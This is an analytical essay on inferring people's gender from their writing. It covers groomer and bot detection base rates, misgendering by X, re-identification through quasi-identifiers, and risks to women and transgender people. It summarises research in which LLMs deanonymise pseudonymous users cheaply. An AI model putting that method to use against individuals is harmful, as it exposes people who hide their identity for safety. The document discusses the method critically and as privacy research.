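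The Next Web's *Think it’s easy to hide your true identity online?* (2012) reported that a British law enforcement body was the first commercial user of software built to find groomers. It suggested that businesses could also use the software to match their advertising to the way a customer writes.

### One hundred impostors among 100,000 accounts

Impostors are rare, and this causes more trouble than any weakness in the classifier. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts whose owners say they are girls, but 100 of the owners are adult men. A classifier labels 80% of the men and 20% of the real girls as male. If the platform flags every account where the label and the profile disagree, it will flag 80 men and 19,980 girls.

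| | Impostors | Real girls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 19,980 | 20,060 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 79,920 | 79,940 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 20,060 flagged accounts, or 0.4%, belong to impostors. At five minutes per account, checking them all would take a moderator about 1,670 hours and still miss 20 impostors. With the error rates that van de Loo and colleagues measured on Netlog, the system would catch 53 impostors and wrongly flag about 20,300 girls, so 0.26% of the flags would be correct.

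A platform can't suspend people on that basis. It shouldn't ask all of them for identity documents either, because more than 99% of them would be girls who had told the truth about their gender.

A flagged account is still more likely than a random one to belong to an impostor (0.4% versus 0.1%), so combining the flag with better evidence can help. Van de Loo and colleagues proposed a system in which one program looks for a mismatch between a user's stated age or gender and their writing. If it finds one, a second program checks the conversation for sexual content and signs of grooming. A human moderator sees the case only if both programs raise an alarm.

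Suppose the second program flags 90% of impostors and 1% of real girls, and that its mistakes are independent of the gender classifier's. These rates are invented and generous to the program.

| Accounts that moderators check | Number | Impostors among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the gender classifier flags | 20,060 | 80 | 0.4% |
| All that the grooming filter flags | 1,089 | 90 | 8% |
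| Only those that both flag | 272 | 72 | 26% |

Most of the benefit comes from the grooming filter. Requiring a gender mismatch as well cuts the moderators' list by three quarters, but it drops 18 impostors whom the filter had found. I think a platform would do better to use the mismatch to decide which cases moderators read first. They would start with the 272 accounts that both programs flagged, then read the other 817, which include those 18 men.

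The benefit shrinks if both programs make the same mistakes. For example, the grooming filter might flag a girl who swears and talks about sex with her friends, and the gender classifier might also label her male. The 26% figure would then be too high.

The same gender classifier's flags would be right much more often for the police, who usually start with a suspect or a complaint. If 20 of the 100 accounts in an investigation belonged to impostors, the classifier would flag 16 of them along with 16 real girls. Half of its flags would be right, so a tool that would produce too many false flags for a social network might still save a detective time.

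### People who lie about their gender

Some people who give a false gender on their profile are harmless. Magdy, Elkhatib and colleagues (2017), in *Fake it till you make it*, studied "catfishing", or deceiving people with a fake profile, on the social network of the pornography site Pornhub. They cite surveys in which people who swapped gender online said they did so out of curiosity or because they thought the other gender got better treatment. Pornhub users had an obvious incentive to pose as women, because profiles listed as female had an average of 396 friends, compared with 185 for those listed as male.

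About 5,500 of the 99,727 profiles in the study were verified, meaning staff had checked a photo of the owner holding a message linked to the account. Magdy and colleagues used these profiles to train and test a classifier, which was 85.9% accurate using comments alone, 88.7% using the user's network and 92.0% using all the data. It predicted that 25% of the owners of unverified profiles were lying about their gender.

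Nobody knows how many of the flagged users were really catfishing. The full classifier mislabelled 23% of the verified women and 2% of the verified men, so on similar profiles it would wrongly flag honest women about ten times as often as honest men. This may partly explain why the results suggested that women were more likely than men to catfish. Unverified users may also write and behave differently from verified users. Magdy and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they need validation.

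The photo check that produced the reference labels is a better way to expose false profiles than the classifier. But it requires people to show their faces, and many users of such a site would have good reason to refuse.

### Bots and invented people

The 2019 PAN competition also tested how well programs could tell bots from people. Rangel and Rosso report that the best program for English classified 95.95% of accounts correctly, and the best for Spanish 93.33%. The English winner used word frequencies and features such as tweet length, capital letters, links and retweets. It didn't use gender to identify bots, so its result doesn't show that inferred gender helps to find them.

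The test was also easier than real moderation. Half of the accounts were bots, and the organisers had found some of them by searching for phrases like "I'm a bot". Suppose 5% of a platform's accounts were bots, and a program correctly classified 96% of bots and 96% of people. For every 1,000 accounts, it would flag 48 bots and 38 people, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

On average, the English programs missed 30% of the bots that generated their own language, compared with 13% of those that filled in a fixed template, such as a job advert. The most advanced bots of 2019 used methods like Markov chains, which choose each word based on the few words before it and often produce nonsense. LLMs write far more convincingly, so we can learn little from these scores about catching bots in 2026.

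Gender inference could help moderators detect some false personas, such as a man running an account as an invented woman. They could check whether the writing matches the profile's gender, but this wouldn't work if an LLM wrote his posts. The check would probably have missed most of the fake accounts that Alizadeh and colleagues filled with posts by GPT-4o, since other models usually guessed the intended gender.

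### Checking whether moderation is fair

Inferred gender is better suited to checking whether a platform's moderation treats men and women differently. An auditor needs only totals for each group and never has to act on one person's label. But the guesses can still mislead, especially if they come from the same posts that the moderators judged.

Suppose a platform has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and it removes posts by 300 of the women and 200 of the men. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's gender infers it with a classifier that is right for 80% of each group.

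| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True share with a post removed | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Audit, if the classifier's mistakes are random | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Audit, if it takes people who swear for men | 3.2% | 6.8% |

Random mistakes shrink the gap, and an auditor who knows the error rates can correct for that. The last row shows a worse case. It assumes that most of the removed posts contained swearing, which the classifier associates with men, so the classifier labels 150 of the 300 women and 190 of the 200 men as male. Its overall accuracy can still be 80%, but an auditor would conclude that the platform is harsher on men when it is actually harsher on women. The usual correction would make this error larger. An auditor can avoid the problem by inferring gender from first names, which don't depend on what a post says, or by asking a sample of users their gender.

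A real gap doesn't prove that the moderators are unfair, because one group may break the rules more often. An audit is more convincing when the auditor knows what the right decisions were. In the 2019 competition, for example, every account labelled male or female belonged to a human, so calling one a bot was a mistake. Across all the English entries, the programs made this mistake for 8.85% of the men and 3.55% of the women. A platform that suspended the accounts they flagged as bots would wrongly suspend men about two and a half times as often as women. The organisers already had a gender label for each person, so this comparison did not depend on the programs' guesses about gender.

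### What platforms do now

Little public evidence shows whether platforms use inferred gender in moderation. X says it may use "inferences about you" for security, anti-spam and abuse prevention. It mentions gender elsewhere, in connection with advertising and other uses. X's terms could therefore allow it to use gender in moderation, but they do not show that it does.

Age is a more natural thing for moderators to infer than gender, because many rules depend on a user's age and hardly any depend on their gender. Even so, a platform can infer a user's age and not act on it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in more than 1,000 experiments around the start of 2026. When users gave explicit signs of their age, the chatbots estimated it with 93% to 99% accuracy. With only indirect hints, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the chat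 went on. None of the five blocked users it had identified as children.

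## Who is guessed wrongly, and what does that do to them?

A wrong gender label costs an advertiser so little that a platform has hardly any commercial reason to check whose labels are wrong. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga of Leiden University and his co-authors have twice asked users of Twitter, now X, to look up the gender in their account data and report whether it was right. These surveys rely on each person's own judgement, which is better evidence than the strangers' impressions used in many studies.

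### A pilot with 109 people

In May 2020, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues advertised a short survey on Twitter for four days. Twitter had the wrong gender in the accounts of 21 of the 109 people who answered (19%), including 6 of the 24 gay men (25%), 6 of the 37 straight women (16%) and 2 of the 25 straight men (8%).

Twitter mistook six gay men and two straight men for women, which the researchers took as confirming their prediction that it would make this error more often with gay men. But if Twitter had been equally likely to mislabel both groups, a gap at least that large would still turn up by chance in about one such survey in seven. The true error rate could plausibly be from 12% to 45% for gay men and from 2% to 25% for straight men.

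The respondents were not typical users either. They found the survey through Twitter, where one of the researchers had shared it, and people annoyed by a wrong label had more reason to take part. The researchers acknowledge that LGBT people seem to be over-represented.

It is also unclear how many of the labels were guesses. Only 24% of respondents were sure that they had never told Twitter their gender, and 61% did not know whether they had. The researchers designed the pilot to check whether Twitter mislabelled users. It showed that Twitter mislabelled some, but it is weak evidence about which ones.

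### A larger survey of X users

In November 2023, the team ran a much larger survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,523 respondents in its summary and 1,553 in its methods section. The error rate covers only the 722 or so who did not report having given X a gender when they signed up. X had the wrong gender label for 72 of them, or 10%.

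The 2025 paper is mainly about how users felt, and the team covers the errors themselves in a companion paper dated 2026. The counts in the 2025 paper give these error rates:

| Group | Wrong labels | People | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 47 | 367 | 13% |
| Men | 25 | 355 | 7% |
| Straight | 24 | 457 | 5% |
| Not straight | 48 | 265 | 18% |
| Cisgender expression | 38 | 637 | 6% |
| Other gender expression | 34 | 86 | 40% |

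Cisgender people's gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth. The researchers sorted people into the last two groups by how they present their gender to others. The paper lists 52 wrong labels for the cisgender group, but it also reports that 599 of 637 labels were right, which leaves 38 wrong. The paper's comparison of LGBTQ+ respondents with everyone else is unusable, because the right and wrong labels add up to more people than the groups contain.

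People who did not identify simply as a man or a woman were mislabeled far more often than those who did. The researchers seem to have sorted people by sex when comparing women and men, so they counted some non-binary people as women or men. When they removed the 42 people who did not identify simply as either, the errors fell to 26 of 339 women (8%) and 13 of 341 men (4%). Those 42 people had received 33 of the 72 wrong labels.

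Women were still mislabelled about twice as often as men, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Both this difference and the one between straight and other respondents stopped being significant when the researchers considered sex, sexual orientation and gender expression together. Only gender expression still clearly predicted a wrong label, and the odds of a correct label were about seven times lower for people whose expression was not cisgender. Part of the high error rate among gay and bisexual people may therefore come from those who also depart from the usual ways of presenting as a man or a woman.

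### Why 10% is not X's error rate

Respondents were 31 on average and answered in English, and 88% lived in Europe or Africa. Nearly 6% of those in the error analysis did not identify simply as a man or a woman. By comparison, *The association between microaggressions and mental health among UK trans people* cites census data in which transgender, non-binary and gender-diverse people together make up 0.5% of the population of England and Wales. If their share among X's users were 0.5% and the error rates stayed the same, X would mislabel about 6% of people instead of 10%.

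Another weakness biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The people who "had not declared" a gender probably include many who had declared one and forgotten, since few people in the pilot could remember. Their labels would nearly always be right, which would make X's guesses look more accurate than they are.

### Which errors come from the writing?

Neither survey can show which errors came from the text of people's posts, because X also uses other signals. X had labelled one respondent male, and they suspected this was because they mostly posted about research and politics. They may have been right, but the label could also have come from the accounts they followed.

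A test on text alone found a much larger gap between women and men. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that stated the person's gender, age or other such traits, then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight LLM from 2024, to infer each person's gender from the rest. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women male.

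Zaman and Garimella read a sample of the model's explanations for its answers. Questions about Linux, software engineering and finance repeatedly led it to answer "male". Such explanations can be unreliable, but these fit the pattern of errors. A woman who uses ChatGPT mainly to fix code gives the model little other evidence of her gender. People write differently to a chatbot than to their followers, so the 50% may not apply to social media posts.

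Other systems make more mistakes about men, including Tumblr's classifier and the one that van de Loo and colleagues trained on Netlog posts. Both learned from groups with more women than men. Which gender a system gets wrong more often depends partly on its training data and on how it handles text with too few clues.

Inferring gender from first names also produces unequal errors. The service Genderize.io mislabelled 4.6% of the scholars in a study that asked them their gender. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, a summary on the site of the related service Agify, reports that Genderize.io mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, and that it mislabelled 43% of the Chinese women.

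Gender is hard to infer from Chinese names partly because different characters can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of Juan, a man's name in Spanish but also the spelling of a character common in Chinese women's names. A platform that relied on a tool that infers gender from names could report an overall error rate below 5% while getting nearly half of one group wrong.

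### Errors that two labels make certain

Some people get a wrong label because the clue a program relies on is more common among the other gender. Lockhart (2023) uses the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of the Leslies in the records are women, a program that always picks the likelier gender will label every Leslie female and be wrong about the other 23%. Better use of the same records can't fix this, but adding the Leslies' posts could correct some of the labels.

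A program that must answer "male" or "female" will mislabel every non-binary person, however much evidence it has. Genderize.io mislabelled all 139 non-binary scholars in the study. In the X survey, 3.1% of respondents identified as non-binary, 0.5% gave another gender and 0.3% reported none. Even if a two-label classifier had labelled every man and woman correctly, it would have mislabelled nearly 4% of respondents.

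Nine of the 42 people who did not identify simply as a man or a woman said X's label was right. Some may have been transgender men or women, whom a two-label system can label correctly. Others may have entered their own description and forgotten doing so.

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper on automatic gender recognition, distinguishes two kinds of misgendering. The first is labeling a transgender woman male, which denies that she belongs to the gender she identifies with. The second is labeling a non-binary person male or female, which excludes their gender altogether. Better evidence could prevent the first mistake but not the second, which occurs because the system's only labels are male and female.

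A system that must label every author as a man or a woman will always be wrong about non-binary people. Letting it abstain makes this error avoidable, but it may still label a non-binary person as a woman if it confidently associates their writing with women.

### What users thought about it

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered the question "Should Twitter assume your gender?" Of those who took a side, 74% were opposed. About a quarter of all respondents were neutral, so a little over half of the total were opposed and fewer than a fifth were in favor. The word "assume" may have encouraged some people to object.

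Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues conclude that people with a correct label are mostly indifferent, but their own figures fit this poorly. Half of the respondents, more than 700 people, objected, and only 72 respondents had wrong labels. Many of those who objected must therefore have been people whom X had labelled correctly or who had told it their gender themselves.

A wrong label made people more hostile to the guessing. Among respondents who took a side, those whom X had mislabelled had 37% lower odds of giving a more favourable answer about the guessing, and 68% lower odds on a question about not being able to remove gender from Twitter. Women had 47% lower odds than men of giving a more favourable answer about the guessing.

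In their own words, respondents mostly raised harm, privacy and surprise. The quoted comments on harm all come from people imagining how someone else might feel. One respondent was not transgender and not bothered, but thought a wrong label could be quite harmful to a transgender person. Comments on privacy were more personal, such as "I feel like my privacy would be invaded", an objection that applies just as much to a correct guess.

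Others called the practice "odd" or "strange", and one pointed out that they had never mentioned their gender. Their surprise is understandable, since many respondents had probably never looked at the label before the survey told them to. On a computer, users had to click through several menus and enter their password to see it, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app.

### Does a wrong label harm the person?

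X uses inferred gender to choose ads and rank posts, so a hidden label can affect someone who has never seen it. But it can hurt their feelings only once they find it or guess it from the ads. In 2020, a non-binary writer for Inverse opened their account page and found that Twitter had labelled them female (*Twitter is guessing users' genders to sell ads*).

*Improving “Life Chances”*, a review of policies affecting transgender people in the United States, reports that misgendering is associated with psychological distress, especially among people who use the pronouns "they" and "them". The finding does not concern software, but it gives reason to take software's wrong guesses about gender seriously. It is also a correlation, so it doesn't show how much of the distress misgendering causes. People who are already distressed may notice or remember more misgendering, and people who are often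 misgendered may face other hostility as well.

When software guesses someone's gender wrongly and records it in a settings menu, the error should do less damage than a colleague misgendering them every day. The colleague knows the person, other people hear the mistake, and it keeps happening. The wrong entry is private, and someone who knows where to look can correct it in a minute.

Misgendering by a machine might also do more harm than misgendering by a person. Research by Foad Hamidi and others, cited in the 2021 paper on the pilot, suggests that many people see it as more harmful. Dong and Wang argue that technology seems objective, which can make its guesses look like facts. They add that people can challenge each other's expectations about gender in conversation, whereas a classifier keeps applying the same ones until its developer changes it. A single wrong label can also shape many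 ads and recommendations, so a user may see its effects repeatedly without knowing the cause.

The evidence indicates that people whom X mislabels like the practice less, and that the groups it mislabels most often are ones for whom misgendering by other people is already linked to distress. It does not establish how much distress a wrong label on a social media account causes. The X survey measured opinions only once, among people whom researchers had just sent to look at the label. Some used strong words about being unable to remove it, including "oppressed" and "helpless and sad". To measure an effect on mental health, researchers would have to follow people from before they discovered the label until well afterwards.

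### Would better guesses or a third label solve the problem?

A more accurate classifier would help many people, including the women Llama labelled as men because they asked about code. It would do much less for the group with the highest error rate. If X had correctly labelled every respondent who identified as a man or a woman, 33 of the 72 wrong labels would have remained. Greater accuracy may also require more posts, contacts and browsing records, which would be worse for people who object on privacy grounds.

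Some critics object to accurate guesses too. In *The Misgendering Machines*, a critique of software that guesses gender from faces, Keyes called a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms". Dong and Wang likewise argue that even a correct guess treats gender as something an outsider can determine, and so weakens a person's authority over their own.

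A third label is simple to add to a form, where people state their own gender. Twitter let users replace its guess with their own description, and a program that reads such statements can also use a third label. *Interact and React* (2025), a study of software developers, labelled people non-binary only if their online biography indicated it. It identified 566 non-binary users and put people without a clear gender in a separate "anonymous" group. This method records declared gender, so it misses non-binary people who don't mention it.

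Inferring a third label, non-binary, from ordinary posts is much harder. Training the classifier would require posts by many people known to be non-binary, so someone would first have to collect information about who is non-binary. Because the group is small, even a good classifier would wrongly label far more people as non-binary than it would correctly identify.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, 500 of them non-binary, and its two-label classifier is right for 90% of the men and women. The platform then adds a third label. The new classifier gives this label to 80% of the non-binary users and, by mistake, to 2% of everyone else.

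| | Given the third label | Not given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary users | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Men and women | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

The change would correct 400 labels. It would also take a correct label away from about 1,800 men and women, if it is equally likely to mislabel people whom the old classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly. Only 17% of the people labelled non-binary would be non-binary. The platform would also hold a list of 2,390 people it had labelled as members of a small and often mistreated minority, including 400 who are non-binary and may have told no one.

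A single extra category would also lump together people who describe themselves very differently, as Dong and Wang point out. It also wouldn't suit someone whose gender changes over time. *Submission Gender Equality the Digital Space and the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the advocacy group GATE, raises this concern about fixed categories in general. Asking users to correct the guess creates a similar problem to collecting training data, because a person who wants the right label has to disclose the gender they had kept to themselves.

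Using only the labels "male" and "female" is easier to defend when the aim is to study how other people treat someone. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) studies a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers inferred gender from names and countries to estimate which gender other users would probably perceive, and they expected most users to think in terms of men and women. A non-binary person whom everyone takes for a woman may be treated as one, so "female" can be a useful label for this purpose. But the researchers say they will drop the word "perceived" for the rest of the paper, which makes it easy to forget that the labels describe how others see a user.

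Dong and Wang hold that every guess at a person's gender is illegitimate to some degree, but that guesses can still validly measure discrimination against women. They accept such research only if the benefit is real and no other reasonable method is available, and they warn that it cannot properly measure discrimination against transgender and non-binary people. This exception doesn't cover advertising labels, because platforms apply them to individuals and don't use them to detect discrimination.

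In 2021, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recommended a simpler approach, in which platforms ask users their gender and, if they decline to answer, don't infer it without their consent. A form can offer as many answers as people need, and no one has to train a classifier to recognize how non-binary people write. Platforms would lose the inferred labels for people who don't answer, including the correct ones, and advertisers would have to reach those people some other way.

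## What is exposed when inferred gender is tied to an identity?

A correct guess about someone's gender can harm them more than a wrong one. Suppose Casey is a woman who left her gender off her profile because a violent former partner is looking for her. He finds an account that might be hers and asks a chatbot who wrote the posts. He will probably move on to another account if it answers "a man", but "a woman" gives him a reason to keep reading.

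Guessing an author's gender is the first of three steps, and each does a different kind of damage. This first step, labelling, infers the gender of the person behind a pseudonymous account, one that does not show its owner's real name. It reveals only that the account probably belongs to a woman, for example. Linking means working out who owns the account, which attaches everything in the posts to a name. Passing on means giving the label to somebody else, such as an employer, an advertiser or a government.

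Labelling an account with a gender and linking it to a person don't always happen together. A stranger can label Casey's account without learning her name, while a platform may have had her name or email address since she signed up. But labelling can make linking easier, because gender narrows down who the author could be.

### How gender narrows a search

Gender identifies hardly anyone by itself. It is a quasi-identifier, a trait that helps to identify a person in combination with others. Suppose someone is looking for the author of an account in a city of a million people, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 80 years:

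| What the searcher knows | People who match |
|---|---|
| The city | 1,000,000 |
| Gender | 500,000 |
| Year of birth (1 in 80) | 6,250 |
| An occupation held by 1 person in 500 | about 12 |

Gender narrows the search least. It halves the list, while the year of birth divides it by 80 and the occupation by 500. Without gender, the searcher would have 25 names instead of 12, and could check either list by hand. Gender matters most at the end of a search. If the other clues lead to a husband and wife, it can settle which of them wrote the posts.

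This calculation assumes that the traits are independent, but real occupations differ from the city in their mix of ages and genders. The city has 2,000 people in this occupation. If 90% of them are women, each year of birth has about 22 women and two or three men, so the same three facts would expose a man far more than a woman.

The calculation also assumes that the searcher's three facts about the author are correct. If the searcher inferred all three from posts, and each guess independently had an 85% chance of being right, all three would be right 61% of the time. In the other 39% of cases, the author would not be on the list of 12.

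A few ordinary details can be enough to identify a person. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used the 1990 US census to estimate that gender, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (a postal area) were probably enough to identify 87% of the population. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Sweeney also bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name and address along with the same three details, which also appeared in hospital data that states released without names. Anyone with both datasets could try to match voters' names to hospital records.

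The estimate that gender, ZIP code and full date of birth uniquely identify 87% of the US population is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and found 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle could not explain the difference from the earlier estimate, though he suspected that the 1990 tables gave ages too coarsely for each ZIP code. His figures are safer to use because he published his method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

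Golle's figure also gives a rough estimate of how much gender helps to identify someone. If a woman has a 63% chance of being the only woman with her ZIP code and date of birth, and her ZIP code has as many men her age as women, she has about a 40% chance of being the only person with that ZIP code and date of birth. Knowing her gender therefore raises the chance of singling her out from about 40% to 63%.

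People posting online reveal their age more often than their full date of birth, which protects them a good deal. Golle found that gender, ZIP code and year of birth identified only 0.2% of the population. The typical person under 50 shared those three traits with about 200 people, or with about 3,000 if the searcher knew the county instead of the ZIP code. The invented city's figure of 6,250 is therefore plausible for a large place. If the searcher also knew the person's occupation, and 1 person in 500 held it, Golle's 3,000 would fall to about six.

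Companies that release data without names often argue that nobody can be sure a match is the right person, because the data cover only part of the population. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a statistical model to calculate how likely a match is to be right. They applied it to the case of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, whom Sweeney had matched to his medical records by ZIP code, date of birth and gender. They estimated a 58% chance that nobody else shared all three traits. The chance that the match was right was higher, at 77%, because a searcher choosing between two matching people still picks the right one half the time.

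If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%. Rocher and colleagues estimate that 15 such traits would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Someone who posts about family life for years could easily mention several of them, including how many children they have.

### Naming people from what they write

For a long time, people who wrote under pseudonyms were safe mainly because identifying them took hours of skilled work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that AI systems can now do this work for $1 to $4 per profile. Their main test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The system identified 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right.

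A typical pseudonymous user would be harder to identify than the users in this test, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers needed those links to check the system's answers, but people who post them may take less care to hide who they are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the test profiles were much easier to identify than most, even with the direct identifiers removed. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the system named between 25% and 52% of the users, and between 72% and 90% of those names were correct.

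The researchers also tested the system on interviews with 33 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. They judged that the system had identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, but could not fully verify this.

These results are based on everything the person had written, and gender was probably a small part of it. A description of a research project can be enough to identify the scientist who wrote it, while a gender label rules out only about half of the candidates. A user who hid her gender but kept writing about her work would therefore gain little protection against this kind of search.

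### Who gets blamed for someone else's posts

The 25 wrong names in the Hacker News test belonged to people who had not written the posts. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) found that gender can affect whom authorship attribution wrongly names. In this method, a program compares a text with writing samples from several suspects and picks the one whose writing is most similar. The study used comments by 6,982 Reddit users who had described themselves as women, men or transgender in the tags next to their usernames, and tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 suspects.

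When the true author was among the suspects, the program was right roughly 70% to 90% of the time, depending mostly on the size of the group. It made about as many mistakes on women's texts as on men's. Mixing transgender users with women or men didn't change its accuracy either, so being transgender made people neither harder nor easier to identify.

The researchers then removed the true author from the group of suspects, so the program had to pick someone who hadn't written the text. Whether the author was a woman or a man, the program more often picked someone of the same gender. The evidence for this was weaker with 16 suspects than with four or eight.

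Wyss and Overdorf give the example of a company that wants to know which employee complained about it anonymously on Reddit. Suppose it uses a program to test eight women and eight men, but the author is a woman who has already left. If 60% of false accusations in such cases fell on women (an invented figure), each woman would have a 7.5% chance of being accused and each man a 5% chance. If the program accused a woman, her gender would not confirm the result, even if the complaint sounded as if a woman wrote it. The program had already favoured people who write like the author, and gender is part of that resemblance, so a manager who treated it as confirmation would be counting the same clue twice.

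Moderators face the same problem when they use writing style to find a banned user's other accounts. If the banned user is a woman with no other account on the forum, anyone they wrongly suspend is more likely to be a woman. They can reduce the risk by letting the program return "none of these" and by requiring evidence that doesn't come from the writing.

### How platforms link accounts to people

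A platform seldom needs writing style to link an account to a person. X's help page *About personalization based on your inferred identity* explains that X connects an account with every browser or device its owner logs in from. X can also receive information about devices when nobody is logged in, for example from advertisers' websites and other sites that display X posts. It then infers which devices belong together, mostly from the time of each visit and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. In X's example, someone uses the app on a phone at around the same time, and on the same network, as a laptop that visits sports websites. X may infer that the devices are related and show sports ads on the phone.

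X may also connect an account with email addresses that share a first name, a last name or initials with the one the user gave. X holds these other addresses as hashes, codes computed so that the same address always produces the same code. An advertiser targeting one of those addresses can then reach the account.

Suppose Casey signed up for X with a private address that contains her initials and surname. A shop that knows only her work address might be able to advertise to her pseudonymous account, although she never gave X that address. Users can limit this matching with the "Personalize based on your inferred identity" setting.

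X also infers gender, so its records can hold a gender label for an account next to clues to its owner's identity. The help page describes personalisation and advertising, and does not suggest that X tells advertisers or other users who owns an account. But anyone who obtained the records, such as a hacker or a dishonest employee, could get both the label and the identity clues. This risk is inferred from what the records could contain.

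The matching can also be wrong, because people who live together often share an internet connection and relatives often share a surname. If X connected Casey's account with her brother's laptop, his browsing could affect which ads she sees. It might also affect the gender X infers for her, since X lists cookies and partners' data among the information it uses to make inferences.

TikTok's privacy policy of March 2025 described similar matching, in which advertisers send TikTok hashed email addresses and phone numbers that help it match people's activity elsewhere with their TikTok accounts. The policy also allowed TikTok to respond to court orders, law enforcement requests and government inquiries by disclosing any information it collected. But it listed inferring gender as a use of information, not as a kind of information collected, so it is unclear whether such a disclosure could include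 an inferred gender label.

### Women who write under neutral names

Some women hide their gender online to avoid abuse, and there is evidence that a female name attracts it. In 2006, Michel Cukier and Robert Meyer placed automated accounts with female, male and ambiguous usernames in chat rooms. The University of Maryland (2006) reported that accounts with female usernames received an average of 163 threatening or sexually explicit private messages a day, 25 times as many as those with male or ambiguous usernames. The researchers chose the usernames, so differences between women's and men's behaviour can't explain the gap.

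An ambiguous name gave only partial protection. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gender bias discovery was accidental*, accounts with ambiguous names were six times as likely as those with male names to receive malicious messages. This is hard to reconcile with the university's summary, which groups ambiguous and male names together, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The chat rooms of 2006 also had much less moderation than large platforms have now.

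More recent surveys show a smaller and less uniform difference. *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms* (2024) found that women were more likely than men to report being direct targets of misogyny, cyberstalking and cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images). It found no significant difference for six other harms.

Women may report fewer attacks than they would if they didn't already take precautions. Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed UK adults for *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* and found that women were more afraid than men of every harm the survey covered. Only 24% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with almost 40% of men.

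Hiding one's gender is one of those precautions, and it is well documented in research on video games. *A Metasynthesis on Perceptions of Sexism Among Video Game Players*, a review of earlier studies, covers ten articles on how women deal with sexism in games. In most of the studies, women concealed their gender to avoid sexism, for example by choosing a neutral username or staying off voice chat.

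In *Navigating the feminine in massively multiplayer online games*, a study of World of Warcraft, one player said that when she and a friend played female characters, four men followed them around. The men pressed her friend to undress her character and dance for money. The two women switched to male characters and had no more trouble.

Gender inference threatens this protection because a neutral name hides only one clue. Names are usually the best clue, but GPT-4 correctly inferred the gender of 90% of Twitter users from 100 tweets alone. A harasser looking for women could check accounts with neutral names instead of waiting for the owners to reveal their gender, and could send abuse without knowing who the owners are.

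There is documented evidence that women are abused online and that some hide their gender. The risk that harassers will use software to find these women has been argued rather than documented, and it depends on how much effort harassers are willing to make. Most men who message anyone with a female name in a chat room would probably not bother to analyse everyone else's posts, but a former partner already looking for one woman might.

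A label that stays inside a platform's advertising system is less dangerous in this respect, because other users can't see it. Casey's former partner can't look up the gender X has inferred for her, though he can read her public posts and guess.

### Transgender people

A correct gender label can endanger some transgender people by outing them. Suppose that Casey is a transgender woman who has not told her family or employer, and that her identity documents still list her as male. If a program labels her account female and somebody links the account to her legal name, the mismatch with her documents suggests that she is transgender. An incorrect label of male would have matched her documents and would not have outed her.

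A conflict between a person's inferred gender and the gender on their identity document is weak evidence that they are transgender. Suppose a platform has checked the documents of 100,000 people, including 500 transgender men and women whose documents show their former gender. Its classifier infers gender correctly for 90% of people in both groups. The inferred gender will conflict with the documents of 450 transgender people and 9,950 others, so only about 4% of the people with conflicting records would be transgender. Someone who treated every conflict as proof would expose 450 transgender people and falsely identify more than 20 times as many others as transgender.

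Labels can also conflict with each other over time. A person who transitions may change what they write about and how they describe themselves. If a platform infers gender again every few months and keeps the old results, a change from "male" to "female" could suggest a transition that neither label would reveal alone. The change could also be an ordinary error, because a classifier's output may change for anyone whose score is near the cut-off. A person who finds the new label correct might not think to ask whether the platform kept the old one.

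In January 2026, many people in the United States feared that TikTok had started collecting information about users' gender identity. The company had moved its US business to a new joint venture and required users to accept a new privacy policy. *TikTok’s Gender Identity Tracking Raises Red Flag for Trans Users*, an opinion piece on TransVitae, a website for transgender people, argued that TikTok now treated gender identity as something to track and infer. It warned that the government could demand the data, and pointed to the political ties of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle is one of the new investors.

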